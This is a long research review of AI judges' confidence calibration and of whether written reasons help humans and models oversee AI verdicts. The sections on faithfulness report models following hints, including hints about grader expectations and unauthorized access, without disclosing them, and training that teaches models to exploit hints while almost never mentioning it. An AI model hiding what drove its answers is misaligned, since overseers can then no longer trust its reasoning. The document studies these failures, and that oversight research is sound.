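A developer can catch some of a judge's mistakes without knowing the right answers, by rechecking the judge's least confident verdicts. Suppose a model judge gets 150 of 1,000 verdicts wrong and a person has time to recheck 200. If 100 of the errors are among the 200 least confident verdicts, the person can correct those and leave only 50. Suppose instead that reasoning cuts the judge's errors to 100 but makes it equally confident in every verdict. The person then has to pick 200 verdicts at random, which should turn up about 20 errors and leave 80, so the final labels are worse even though the judge is more accurate.

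*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a system of this kind. A cheap judge gives a decision without a written rationale, and the system accepts the decision if the judge assigns it a high enough probability. A stronger judge decides the remaining cases. Confidence also matters when a developer averages verdicts, since a verdict given with 55% confidence should count for less than one given with 95%.

Confidence can be poorly calibrated, meaning too high or too low overall, or it can fail to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. A judge that is always 80% sure and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a developer decide which verdicts to recheck. A judge that is 99% sure when it is right and 95% sure when it is wrong is badly overconfident, but a developer could catch every error by rechecking the verdicts given with 95% confidence.

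Model judges tend to be overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 mostly gave confidence levels between 90% and 100%, but their accuracy was well below that. A developer who uses these confidence levels to filter training data will keep some flawed answers and throw away some good ones.

### Explaining a possibility makes it seem likelier

People who explain why something might be true become more confident that it is true. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people had to explain or imagine a possibility. He argued that they become more confident because they temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they see the problem in its terms, interpret the evidence to fit it and look for more evidence that fits, so they pay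 less attention to the alternatives. A reviewer who has to explain why a patch is safe must likewise temporarily assume that it is safe.

This needn't be a mistake, because people may think of good evidence while explaining. Wilson and LaFleur (1995), in *Knowing What You'll Do*, compared people's predictions with their behavior. In three studies, college students predicted whether they would act in various friendly or unfriendly ways toward an acquaintance. Some first analyzed why they would or wouldn't. These students were more likely to say that they would do whatever they were asked about, but giving reasons didn't change what they did, so their predictions were less accurate.

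Their confidence in the predictions stayed the same while their accuracy fell, so they were more overconfident than students who hadn't given reasons. The effects were largest when the behavior didn't match how the student felt about the person, such as an unfriendly act toward someone they liked. In those cases, finding a few reasons for the act led students to set aside a feeling that would have given a better prediction.

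### When justifying lowers confidence

Giving reasons sometimes lowers confidence. People who had to justify their estimates of how poisonous a bug was became slightly less confident in those estimates, and people who try to explain how a zipper works then rate their own understanding lower.

People can visibly fail at those tasks. Someone explaining how a zipper works either knows the next step or doesn't. The bug judges had to write something that would let a stranger reproduce their estimate. By contrast, almost anyone can find a reason for an answer they already favor. The policy experiments fit this reading, since listing reasons lowered people's ratings of their understanding mainly when they couldn't think of any.

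The effect of giving reasons on confidence also depends on which answer they support. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%. In earlier studies of this kind, when people said 90%, they were right only about 75% of the time.

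In the first experiment, 73 people answered one set of questions normally. For another set, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated the strength of each reason. Their calibration was much better on the second set, and the remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers they had called at least 90% certain.

In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason for the answer didn't change calibration. Koriat and colleagues think this is because people think of supporting reasons anyway when they judge how sure they are. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration. Writing one of each improved it only slightly, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because the reason against was often a qualification of the reason for.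 Another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, which didn't improve calibration.

People found it hard to give reasons against their own answers. Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 of the 66 people in the group asked to do this because they had written only or mostly reasons in favor, though the result held when they were included. Even people who listed reasons on both sides in the first experiment paid little attention to those against their chosen answer. Their confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for the chosen answer, and at zero with the strength of their first reason for the rejected one.

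A typical justification box asks for a reason in favor of the verdict. On this evidence, it would leave an overseer about as overconfident as before, and Koehler's review suggests it could increase the overconfidence. But the evidence for the remedy is uncertain, because Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt note in *Option fixation* (2007) that later researchers had difficulty replicating the benefit Koriat and colleagues found.

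Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt tried something simpler. They think that people settle on whichever answer feels familiar, build an explanation for it, and judge their confidence by how good the explanation seems. Because of the illusion of explanatory depth, that makes them too confident. To interrupt this, they had some of 184 students judge each of the two answers to a question about personal finance as if it were the only one on offer, giving the probability that it was true. The researchers then combined the two numbers:

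confidence in A = C(A) / (C(A) + C(B))

A student who gave A 80% and B 40% would have a combined confidence of about 67%. Students who judged the answers separately were less overconfident than students who judged them together, with no significant difference in accuracy. Their confidence also responded more to how plausible the wrong answer was. No one had to write reasons, so making students consider the answer they would otherwise have ignored was apparently enough to reduce their overconfidence.

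### Reading a model judge's score

A model judge's confidence shows in its judgment distribution, the probabilities it gives to each possible score, so there is no need to ask how sure it is. Wang, Zhang and Choi had judges score answers from 1 to 9, then compared verdicts based on the most likely score (the mode) with verdicts based on the probability-weighted average (the mean). The judges were GPT-4o and three much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. They were tested on RewardBench and on 1,132 pairs of answers from MT-Bench where all the human judges had agreed on the better one.

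The mean score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Most of its advantage came from ties. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time without reasoning, its most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs. The mean still picked the better answer in 72% of those pairs, so the judge had a preference that its most likely score didn't show. A finer scale didn't reduce ties, as GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs when it scored from 1 to 99.

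An invented example shows what gets lost. Suppose a judge gives answer A a score of 6 with probability 0.6 and a score of 8 with probability 0.4. It gives answer B a 6 with probability 0.7 and a 3 with probability 0.3. The most likely score is 6 for both, so they tie. The means are

A: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8

B: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1

and A is clearly better. Now suppose the judge reasons first, concludes each time that the answer is decent but unremarkable, and then gives a 6 with near certainty. Both means are now 6, and the preference has disappeared.

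Reasoning had a similar effect on the real judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the spread of each distribution by its standard deviation, rescaled so that the whole range of scores has length 1. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, its average spread was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, or about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. The researchers tested GPT-4o and Llama on both benchmarks in three formats, and reasoning narrowed the distribution every time.

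Reasoning narrowed the judges' distributions, mostly without making the judges more accurate. When the judges gave scores and the developer took the mean, judges without reasoning did better than judges with reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. On RewardBench, with answers scored one at a time, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the verdict came from the mean, but by only 1.4 points when it came from the mode. This is what we would expect if reasoning lowers accuracy by removing information that the mean uses but the mode ignores.

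The size of the effect depended heavily on the judge. Prometheus gained 10.6 points when the reasoning was dropped, while GPT-4o gained only 0.6, even though GPT-4o's distribution had narrowed a great deal. A strong judge may therefore lose little accuracy by giving reasons, but still lose the signal a developer would use to decide which verdicts to recheck.

When the judges compared two answers instead of scoring them, reasoning usually helped. Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75% with reasoning to 33% without it. Wang, Zhang and Choi think that comparing two answers is hard enough for small judges that the gain from reasoning outweighs the loss from the distribution. GPT-4o was again an exception, scoring 90.5% on RewardBench without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Jayarao and colleagues' large gains from reasoning also came from judges that compared two answers, so the two sets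 of results conflict less than they seem to. Wang, Zhang and Choi used only one prompt for each format, asked for only a brief explanation, and tested judges from 2024 that had no special training in reasoning.

The distribution is also useful when swapping the order of the answers changes a judge's verdict. If the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, the two verdicts cancel out, but the average probability is 65%, which favors A. In one test with Llama, combining the probabilities before taking a verdict raised accuracy from 57% to 73%. If reasoning leaves the judge at 100% in one order and 0% in the other, the average is 50%, which favors neither answer.

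### Clamped probabilities in Constitutional AI

Anthropic ran into this problem while developing a method for training a model on another model's verdicts. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a "feedback model" read two responses and a principle, such as choosing the less harmful response, and gave the probability that each was the better choice. These probabilities became the training targets for a preference model, a kind of reward model. When the feedback model answered without reasoning first, using the probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1, probably because they were fairly well calibrated.

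When the feedback model reasoned first, its reasoning usually included which response it preferred. The probability that followed was almost always close to 0 or 1, whatever the merits of the case. Models trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. To correct this, the researchers clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more.

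Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model matches a target probability p when the gap between its two scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). A target of 99% requires a gap of about 4.6, 80% about 1.4, and 60% only about 0.4. Clamping therefore stops training from pushing scores far apart based on one piece of reasoning.

Clamping doesn't restore the differences in confidence that the reasoning removed. If nearly every probability starts out close to 0 or 1, nearly every label becomes 40% or 60%, and an obvious case gets the same label as a close one. According to the paper, graded labels would have required several samples of reasoning for each comparison.

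### Uncertainty that moves between chains

Several samples could help because a judge that reasons again may reach a different conclusion. If s is the score and r is the chain of thought, the total variance of the score has two parts:

Var(s) = E[Var(s | r)] + Var(E[s | r])

The first part of the judge's uncertainty is how unsure it is after finishing a chain, averaged over chains. The second is how much its average score differs from one chain to the next. A developer who reads the probabilities after a single chain sees only the first part. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured narrow distributions using one chain per judgment, so some of the missing uncertainty may have moved into the second part, but they didn't test this.

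In the invented example, suppose each chain commits fully to one score. 40% of chains give A an 8, 30% give B a 3, and the rest give a 6. With one chain per answer, A and B tie when both get a 6, which has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. With five chains per answer, the averages tie only if all ten scores are 6, which has probability 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%. Sampling more chains helps only if they reach different scores, so it wouldn't help if the judge's reasoning always arrived at a 6.

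In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested the idea on models that answer questions about images. They compared three measures of confidence. The first was the probability the model gave to its answer. The second was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The third was how many of ten sampled answers agreed with the most common one.

To see how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, they discarded the least confident answers first and watched how fast the errors disappeared. A score of 1 means that all the wrong answers went first, and 0 is no better than discarding at random. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with each pair of figures showing the result without and then with reasoning:

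| Questions | Accuracy | Probability of the answer | Asking the model | Agreement among ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 79%, 76% | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.71, 0.31 | 0.53, 0.26 |
| General knowledge | 56%, 52% | 0.53, 0.24 | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.48 |
| Expert-level problems | 38%, 46% | 0.45, 0.12 | 0.38, 0.41 | 0.11, 0.43 |
| Visual math | 64%, 70% | 0.43, 0.22 | 0.47, 0.56 | 0.35, 0.68 |

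Reasoning made the probability of the answer a much worse guide to whether it was right on all four sets, including the two where reasoning raised accuracy. Agreement became a better guide on three sets. Welch and colleagues recommend agreement for this reason, but it became half as useful on the cats and dogs set. Recognizing a breed is a perceptual task, and reasoning also lowered accuracy slightly on it, so the chains of reasoning may have added disagreement that had little to do with whether the answer was right.

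Welch and colleagues think the probabilities go wrong because the reasoning already implies the answer. If the reasoning has concluded that a line is 3 inches long, "3" is an easy word to predict next, and its high probability shows only that the model is consistent with itself. To test this, they took 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the reasoning contained the answer, and blanked out the answer there. The model's final answers stayed the same, but the score for how well their probabilities separated right from wrong rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21.

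These models were answering questions, not judging AI outputs, but a judge's score is the same kind of prediction. A judge that writes "this deserves a 6" before giving its score has already stated its answer, just like the model that wrote "3 inches".

Reasoning already takes extra compute, and sampling ten chains takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes a linear probe, which takes less. The probe is a simple formula trained to estimate how likely a reasoning judge's verdict is to be correct, based on the judge's internal activations. It needs no extra samples, but it needs access to those activations, which a developer who rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

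### Reasoning that considers alternatives

Reasoning can also make a model's confidence better calibrated when the model states it in words. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six models trained to reason at length with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. Each model answered, thought about how sure it was, and picked one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure.

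The advantage also appeared on trivia questions, where reasoning makes little difference to accuracy, so greater accuracy doesn't explain it. On one trivia set, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and 4 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B gave more than 80% of its answers one of two confidence levels, around 85% or 95%.

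Yoon and colleagues then edited the reasoning to find out which parts mattered. Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised the gap only from 4 points to 6. When they removed the places where the model considered other answers or changed course, leaving only the steps that supported its final answer, the gap rose to 16, about the same as with no reasoning (15).

This is close to what Koriat and colleagues found in people, whose calibration improved when they had to consider that their chosen answer might be wrong, but not when they gave reasons for it. The likeness could be a coincidence, since the model's confidence may only reflect how many doubts appear in the text it has just written. Either way, a developer who has a judge write a one-sided case for its verdict probably won't get a better estimate of how likely the verdict is to be right.

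These results are harder to reconcile with those of Welch and colleagues, who found that asking Qwen3-VL-8B whether its answer was correct was a less reliable guide on all four sets of questions when they used a version trained to reason. One possible reason is that they asked after the model had answered and measured the probability of "yes", whereas Yoon and colleagues had models work out a level of confidence as part of their reasoning. The questions about images may also have contributed, because a model can reason to a firm conclusion about something it never saw clearly.

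More reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration either. Yoon and colleagues made models keep reasoning by adding "Wait" when they were about to stop, and this didn't consistently improve calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) finds that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply, especially where the extra reasoning doesn't make them more accurate. Having models critically examine their own reasoning generally improved calibration but made Claude more overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports rising overconfidence in small models on questions designed to mislead them.

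*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) finds that on science questions, models stated less confidence and were right less often after longer chains of reasoning. This is consistent with the other results, because long chains are partly a sign of hard questions, whereas raising the limit on reasoning lengthens chains on easy and hard questions alike.

Extra reasoning is least likely to help when the model is missing a fact. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts are in claims about climate and health. Reasoning models got 48.7% right, and larger reasoning budgets made them more overconfident. A model that could search for evidence got 89.3% right.

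## What readers gain and lose from written reasons

Written reasons also affect the people and models that read them. A supervisor may read raters' justifications to decide whose work to trust, and an auditor may read a monitoring model's reasoning to find out why it let an agent delete a database. Overseers also read the reasoning of the AI systems they oversee, because many systems show it along with their answers. Some readers want to know how the writer reached a conclusion and others want to know whether it is right, and the same text can help answer one of these questions while misleading readers about the other.

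### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

People find language models' explanations convincing, but *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that these explanations may not accurately reflect what produced the answer.

A rater may pick the longer of two answers because it is longer, but write that it is "more thorough". A supervisor who reads this can't tell that length decided the choice. They could test for it by padding the shorter answer with repetition and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it does, length mattered, and the reasons are faithful only if they mention it. A model can judge both versions afresh, but a person would remember the first, so psychologists usually compare groups who see different versions.

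People often give reasons that don't match the real causes of their judgments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing their own thinking. If so, their reasons are correct only when the real cause is also a plausible one.

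Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly can't report. They also reanalyzed one of the studies behind the claim and found that its participants knew something about what had influenced them. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with the view of Ericsson and Simon, who considered verbal reports a rich source of data. Ericsson and Simon were mainly defending thinking aloud, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply more to a justification box, where raters explain a decision, usually after making it.

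### Hints that models follow without mentioning

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the faithfulness of 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once as written, then again with each of several hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the model's reasoning and judged whether it openly relied on the hint.

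It did in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model made little difference. The type of hint mattered more:

| Hint | Answers that changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
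| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata includes this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method counted any telltale phrase as an acknowledgment and sent only unclear cases to three other models. The two methods disagree most about the professor, probably because models often mention the professor but then give other reasons for the answer. Whoever scores the responses must decide whether that counts as faithful, and the choice can change the result by more than 40 points.

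Small changes to the test also affect the results. In a 2025 version by Chen, Benton and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints it followed, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledgment was looser or the model had changed.

Some apparent unfaithfulness may also be chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single run is weak evidence. Young gave each type of hint 5,976 times. If 3% of the answers, about 180, would have moved to the hinted option anyway, the model would have had no influence to acknowledge in those cases. They would be over a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row of the table but less than a tenth of the professor cases, so chance can't explain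 much of the low rate there.

Readers also learn less if they see only the final answer. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. In a similar analysis of about 10,500 changed answers, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55% of cases and not at all in 12%. The models weren't necessarily hiding anything, since Young's questions asked them only to select an option, but a developer who stores only the final answers loses most of the evidence.

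Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### When a judge reads the reasoning behind an answer

Unfaithful reasoning could still help a reader check an answer, because the reader may spot a false step whether or not that step produced the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether model judges benefit from seeing reasoning. The judges saw a question and another model's answer, with or without the reasoning that preceded it. They had to judge the answer without reasoning first, replying "certain" if they were sure it was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Tu and colleagues counted "uncertain" as a rejection.

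These are the results for 500 factual questions. The last two columns give shares of all answers, not just of the wrong or right ones.

| Model that answered | Judge | Judge's accuracy, without and with the reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, without and with | Right answers rejected, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 58%, 33% | 38%, 66% | 4%, 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 74%, 74% | 23%, 22% | 3%, 4% |
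| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63%, 76% | 35%, 18% | 2%, 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76%, 84% | 22%, 6% | 2%, 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 76%, 51% | 12%, 49% | 12%, 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 88%, 52% | 9%, 47% | 3%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80%, 49% | 10%, 50% | 10%, 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90%, 56% | 6%, 34% | 4%, 10% |

Qwen3-8B answered only 23% of questions correctly. As a judge of its own answers, it accepted half of the wrong ones when it saw only the answer and 86% when it also saw the reasoning. In one case, a model asked about a woman in a Green Day music video put the song on the wrong album. It then built a consistent story around the wrong woman, which weak judges accepted.

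Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were more selective. Qwen3-8B's reasoning helped them catch wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, but they also rejected more right ones, an understandable mistake because a model can reach a right answer through a bad argument.

This advantage disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning. Every judge then accepted far more wrong answers, and GPT-4o accepted 87% of them. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible and well organized even when it was wrong. Reading the reasoning seems to help a judge who knows enough to find its faults. This is a problem for oversight, where the judge may well know less than the system under review. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and judges that can reason before deciding might check the steps more carefully.

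A developer who tests a judge only on easy mathematics could easily miss the problem. On simple word problems, seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75% to 95%. But 94% of the answers were right, so a judge could score about that well by accepting everything, and Qwen3-8B accepted 99% of the answers. On a harder set of 140 answers, half of them wrong, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 68% to 58%. Even GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%.

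To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. This broke up the flow without adding an error. They then made one or all of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. These are the shares of answers that judges accepted when the statements came at the start:

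| Judge | Original reasoning | Four true statements added | One of the four false | All four false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 61% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 18% | 13% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The inserted statements lowered acceptance mostly by interrupting the reasoning, and false ones usually lowered it a little more than true ones. Both kinds had less effect at the end of the reasoning, where GPT-4o still accepted 39% of answers after reading true statements.

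The statements were all irrelevant to the question, so they shouldn't have changed any verdict. About 45% of the answers in this test were right, but GPT-4o accepted only 18% of all answers, so it must have rejected more than half of the right ones. A judge might reasonably distrust a model that includes irrelevant statements about astronomy, but these judges were clearly reacting to how the reasoning read as well as to whether it supported the answer.

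### Predicting the writer's next answer

Readers may also use reasons to predict what the writer will do in similar cases. An auditor who learns that a judge rejected a patch for lacking a test would expect it to reject the next untested patch too.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test of faithfulness. A model might decide, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its decision. Another model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

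(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to about 82%, removing roughly a third of the errors. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74% to 81%. It rose for all 18 models tested, though only from 66% to 70% for the smallest. This test still works on models that are hard to mislead, unlike tests that rely on hints, which newer models increasingly ignore.

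But when Mayne and colleagues replaced these explanations with ones from unrelated models that had reached the same decision, predictors still got roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. An onlooker could therefore have told predictors most of what they learned, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought about people's explanations of themselves. The advantage of the models' own explanations was small but appeared in all five model families, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

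Some explanations were worse than none. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, sacrificing the men again. A reader relying on its stated principle would have expected it to continue straight both times.

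People gained much less in a study by Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, given its answer to a related question. With GPT-4's explanation, the volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. They guessed first without the explanation and then with it, so even the small gain in accuracy may come from a second look. Some switched from a right guess to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail irrelevant to the new question.

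Model predictors seemed to gain more, but they could decline to guess, and declining counted as an error. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose from 66% to 81% when it saw the reasoning, mostly because it guessed on 92% of the questions instead of 77%. When it guessed, it was right 88% of the time, up from 86%. Both the people and the model committed to answers much more readily but predicted only slightly better.

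The kind of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had three small models answer questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to its accuracy, measured by exact matches:

| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
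| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence in the passage that most affected the answer | 10 to 17 |
| Explanation the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4 |
| Influential evidence from the passage, reworded fluently by another model | About 2 |
| The single most influential word | About 0 |

A program found the influential sentences and words by changing parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. They are therefore tied to what caused the answer, while the model's own account may not be, but they helped less than the model's reasoning did. Fluent wording didn't help, although it had made Tu and colleagues' judges more likely to accept an answer.

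The large gains may come partly from GPT-5-mini learning what the passage contained, since the prompts printed in the paper don't give it the passage. Any text that revealed the contents could help, and another model's reasoning helped nearly as much. When GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers, Llama's own reasoning added 24 points and Qwen's added 23.

In Hong and Roth's earlier study, model predictors gained about as much from explanations written after an answer as from those written before it, so order alone doesn't determine how useful a reason is.

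### What a written reason is evidence of

A reason that played no part in a verdict can still be good evidence that the verdict is right. Suppose a reviewer distrusts the AI system that wrote the shop's patch and decides to reject it before reading the code. When asked for a reason, the reviewer finds that the program charges the card before it updates the order's status. The bug is real, and a supervisor can confirm it without knowing the reviewer's motives. Readers can likewise check the excerpts that crowd workers copied from web pages without knowing the workers' motives.

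The same reason is poor evidence of how the reviewer will judge the next patch. The reviewer may approve one with the same bug if it comes from a system they trust. A supervisor who took the reason at face value would wrongly conclude that this reviewer reliably catches such bugs.

Written reasons are weakest as evidence that something did not influence a verdict. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model judge's preference for well-known authors affects 30% of its verdicts. Suppose also that the judge mentions the author only when the author influenced the verdict, and then as often as Young's models mentioned hints. If the auditor reads the judge's full reasoning and finds no mention of the author, the chance that the author influenced that verdict falls from 30% to about 5%. If the auditor has only the final justification, it falls only to 23%. The 5% figure is optimistic, because a keyword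 count treats any passing mention as a disclosure.

The auditor could learn more by changing the author's name and running the judge again. Human raters can't forget the first version, so for them the auditor can look for patterns across many verdicts instead. A rater might justify hundreds of choices by accuracy but nearly always pick the longer answer, even when a check shows that the shorter one was more accurate. Together, those verdicts reveal an influence that no single justification mentions.

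## When and how to ask an overseer for reasons

Anyone who designs a review form has to decide which verdicts need reasons, whether the reasons come before or after the verdict, and what form they take. Researchers have rarely tested these choices on people who oversee AI, so most of the evidence comes from model judges or from people judging something else.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

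Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested the order directly in model judges. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who compared judges with and without reasoning.) Each judge decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met the criteria in a rubric, one criterion at a time. It wrote a critique before its true-or-false verdict, wrote one after it, or gave only the verdict. An answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. The researchers trained two small models on these rewards, and a stronger model then scored the trained models' answers on four sets of questions. These are the averages, where 1 would mean meeting every criterion:

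| Judge used in training | Critique, then verdict | Verdict only | Verdict, then critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.341 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.353 |

Asking the smaller judge for its critique after its verdict worked best. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. The order made almost no difference with the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, perhaps because it is a reasoning model and can reason before writing either part.

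This explanation does not account for why the smaller judge did slightly better when it had to write a critique after its verdict than when it gave only a verdict. The difference may be chance, or the judge may give better verdicts when the prompt tells it that it must explain them afterward.

Critiques also supported their verdicts more often when the verdict came first. But a judge that has already given its verdict can write the critique to fit, so this agreement doesn't show that the critique is faithful.

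Other tests on models found that it made little difference whether the reasons came before or after the verdict. *CLEV* (2025) reports no significant difference in accuracy or agreement. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, had models check real-world claims against evidence in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B was right 72.5% of the time when it justified its verdict first and 69.7% when it gave the verdict first. For Qwen3-8B, which reasoned beforehand in both cases, the figures were 88.0% and 89.5%. With at most 500 claims, differences this small could be due to chance.

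Devasier found a much larger effect in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which fills in all parts of its text gradually instead of writing from left to right. It can therefore reach a verdict before it finishes the justification. When Devasier delayed the verdict until 90% of the justification was written, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. The model had often reached the right verdict early and then reversed it as its own errors built up. However, the justification was limited to about 48 tokens, and few model judges are diffusion models.

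One argument against having people record their verdict before their reasons is that a reviewer who has just clicked "approve" may look for ways to defend that choice, as Lerner and Tetlock would expect.

Research on essay grading supports putting the overall verdict first. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order*, compared teachers' scores for 257 middle-school essays. Teachers who gave an overall score before scoring six separate qualities, such as organization and voice, gave an average overall score of 2.77 on a six-point scale, close to the 2.79 from teachers who gave only an overall score. Teachers who scored the qualities first gave an average overall score of 3.00. Singer and LeMahieu therefore recommend starting with the overall score.

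They suggest that teachers look for evidence of accomplishment and find more of it when they go through the qualities one by one. But the teachers who scored the qualities first also scored them higher than teachers who scored only the qualities (3.22 versus 2.88 for ideas, for example), and no earlier scoring could have raised those scores. Only six teachers worked in this order, so they may simply have been more generous. The study also had no independent measure of how good the essays were.

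### Recording both verdicts

A team can collect a verdict without reasons and another with them, most simply by running a model judge twice. Jayarao and colleagues' results for their largest judge show how much a disagreement between the two would reveal. Their judge chose between two answers, so the verdicts disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

| Type of prompt | How often the verdicts disagree | Reasoned verdict right when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
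|---|---|---|---|
| Math and code | 18% | 91% | 2% |
| Everyday chat | 5% | 60% | 2% |
| Safety | 9% | 70% | 11% |
| Difficult chat | 27% | 85% | 24% |

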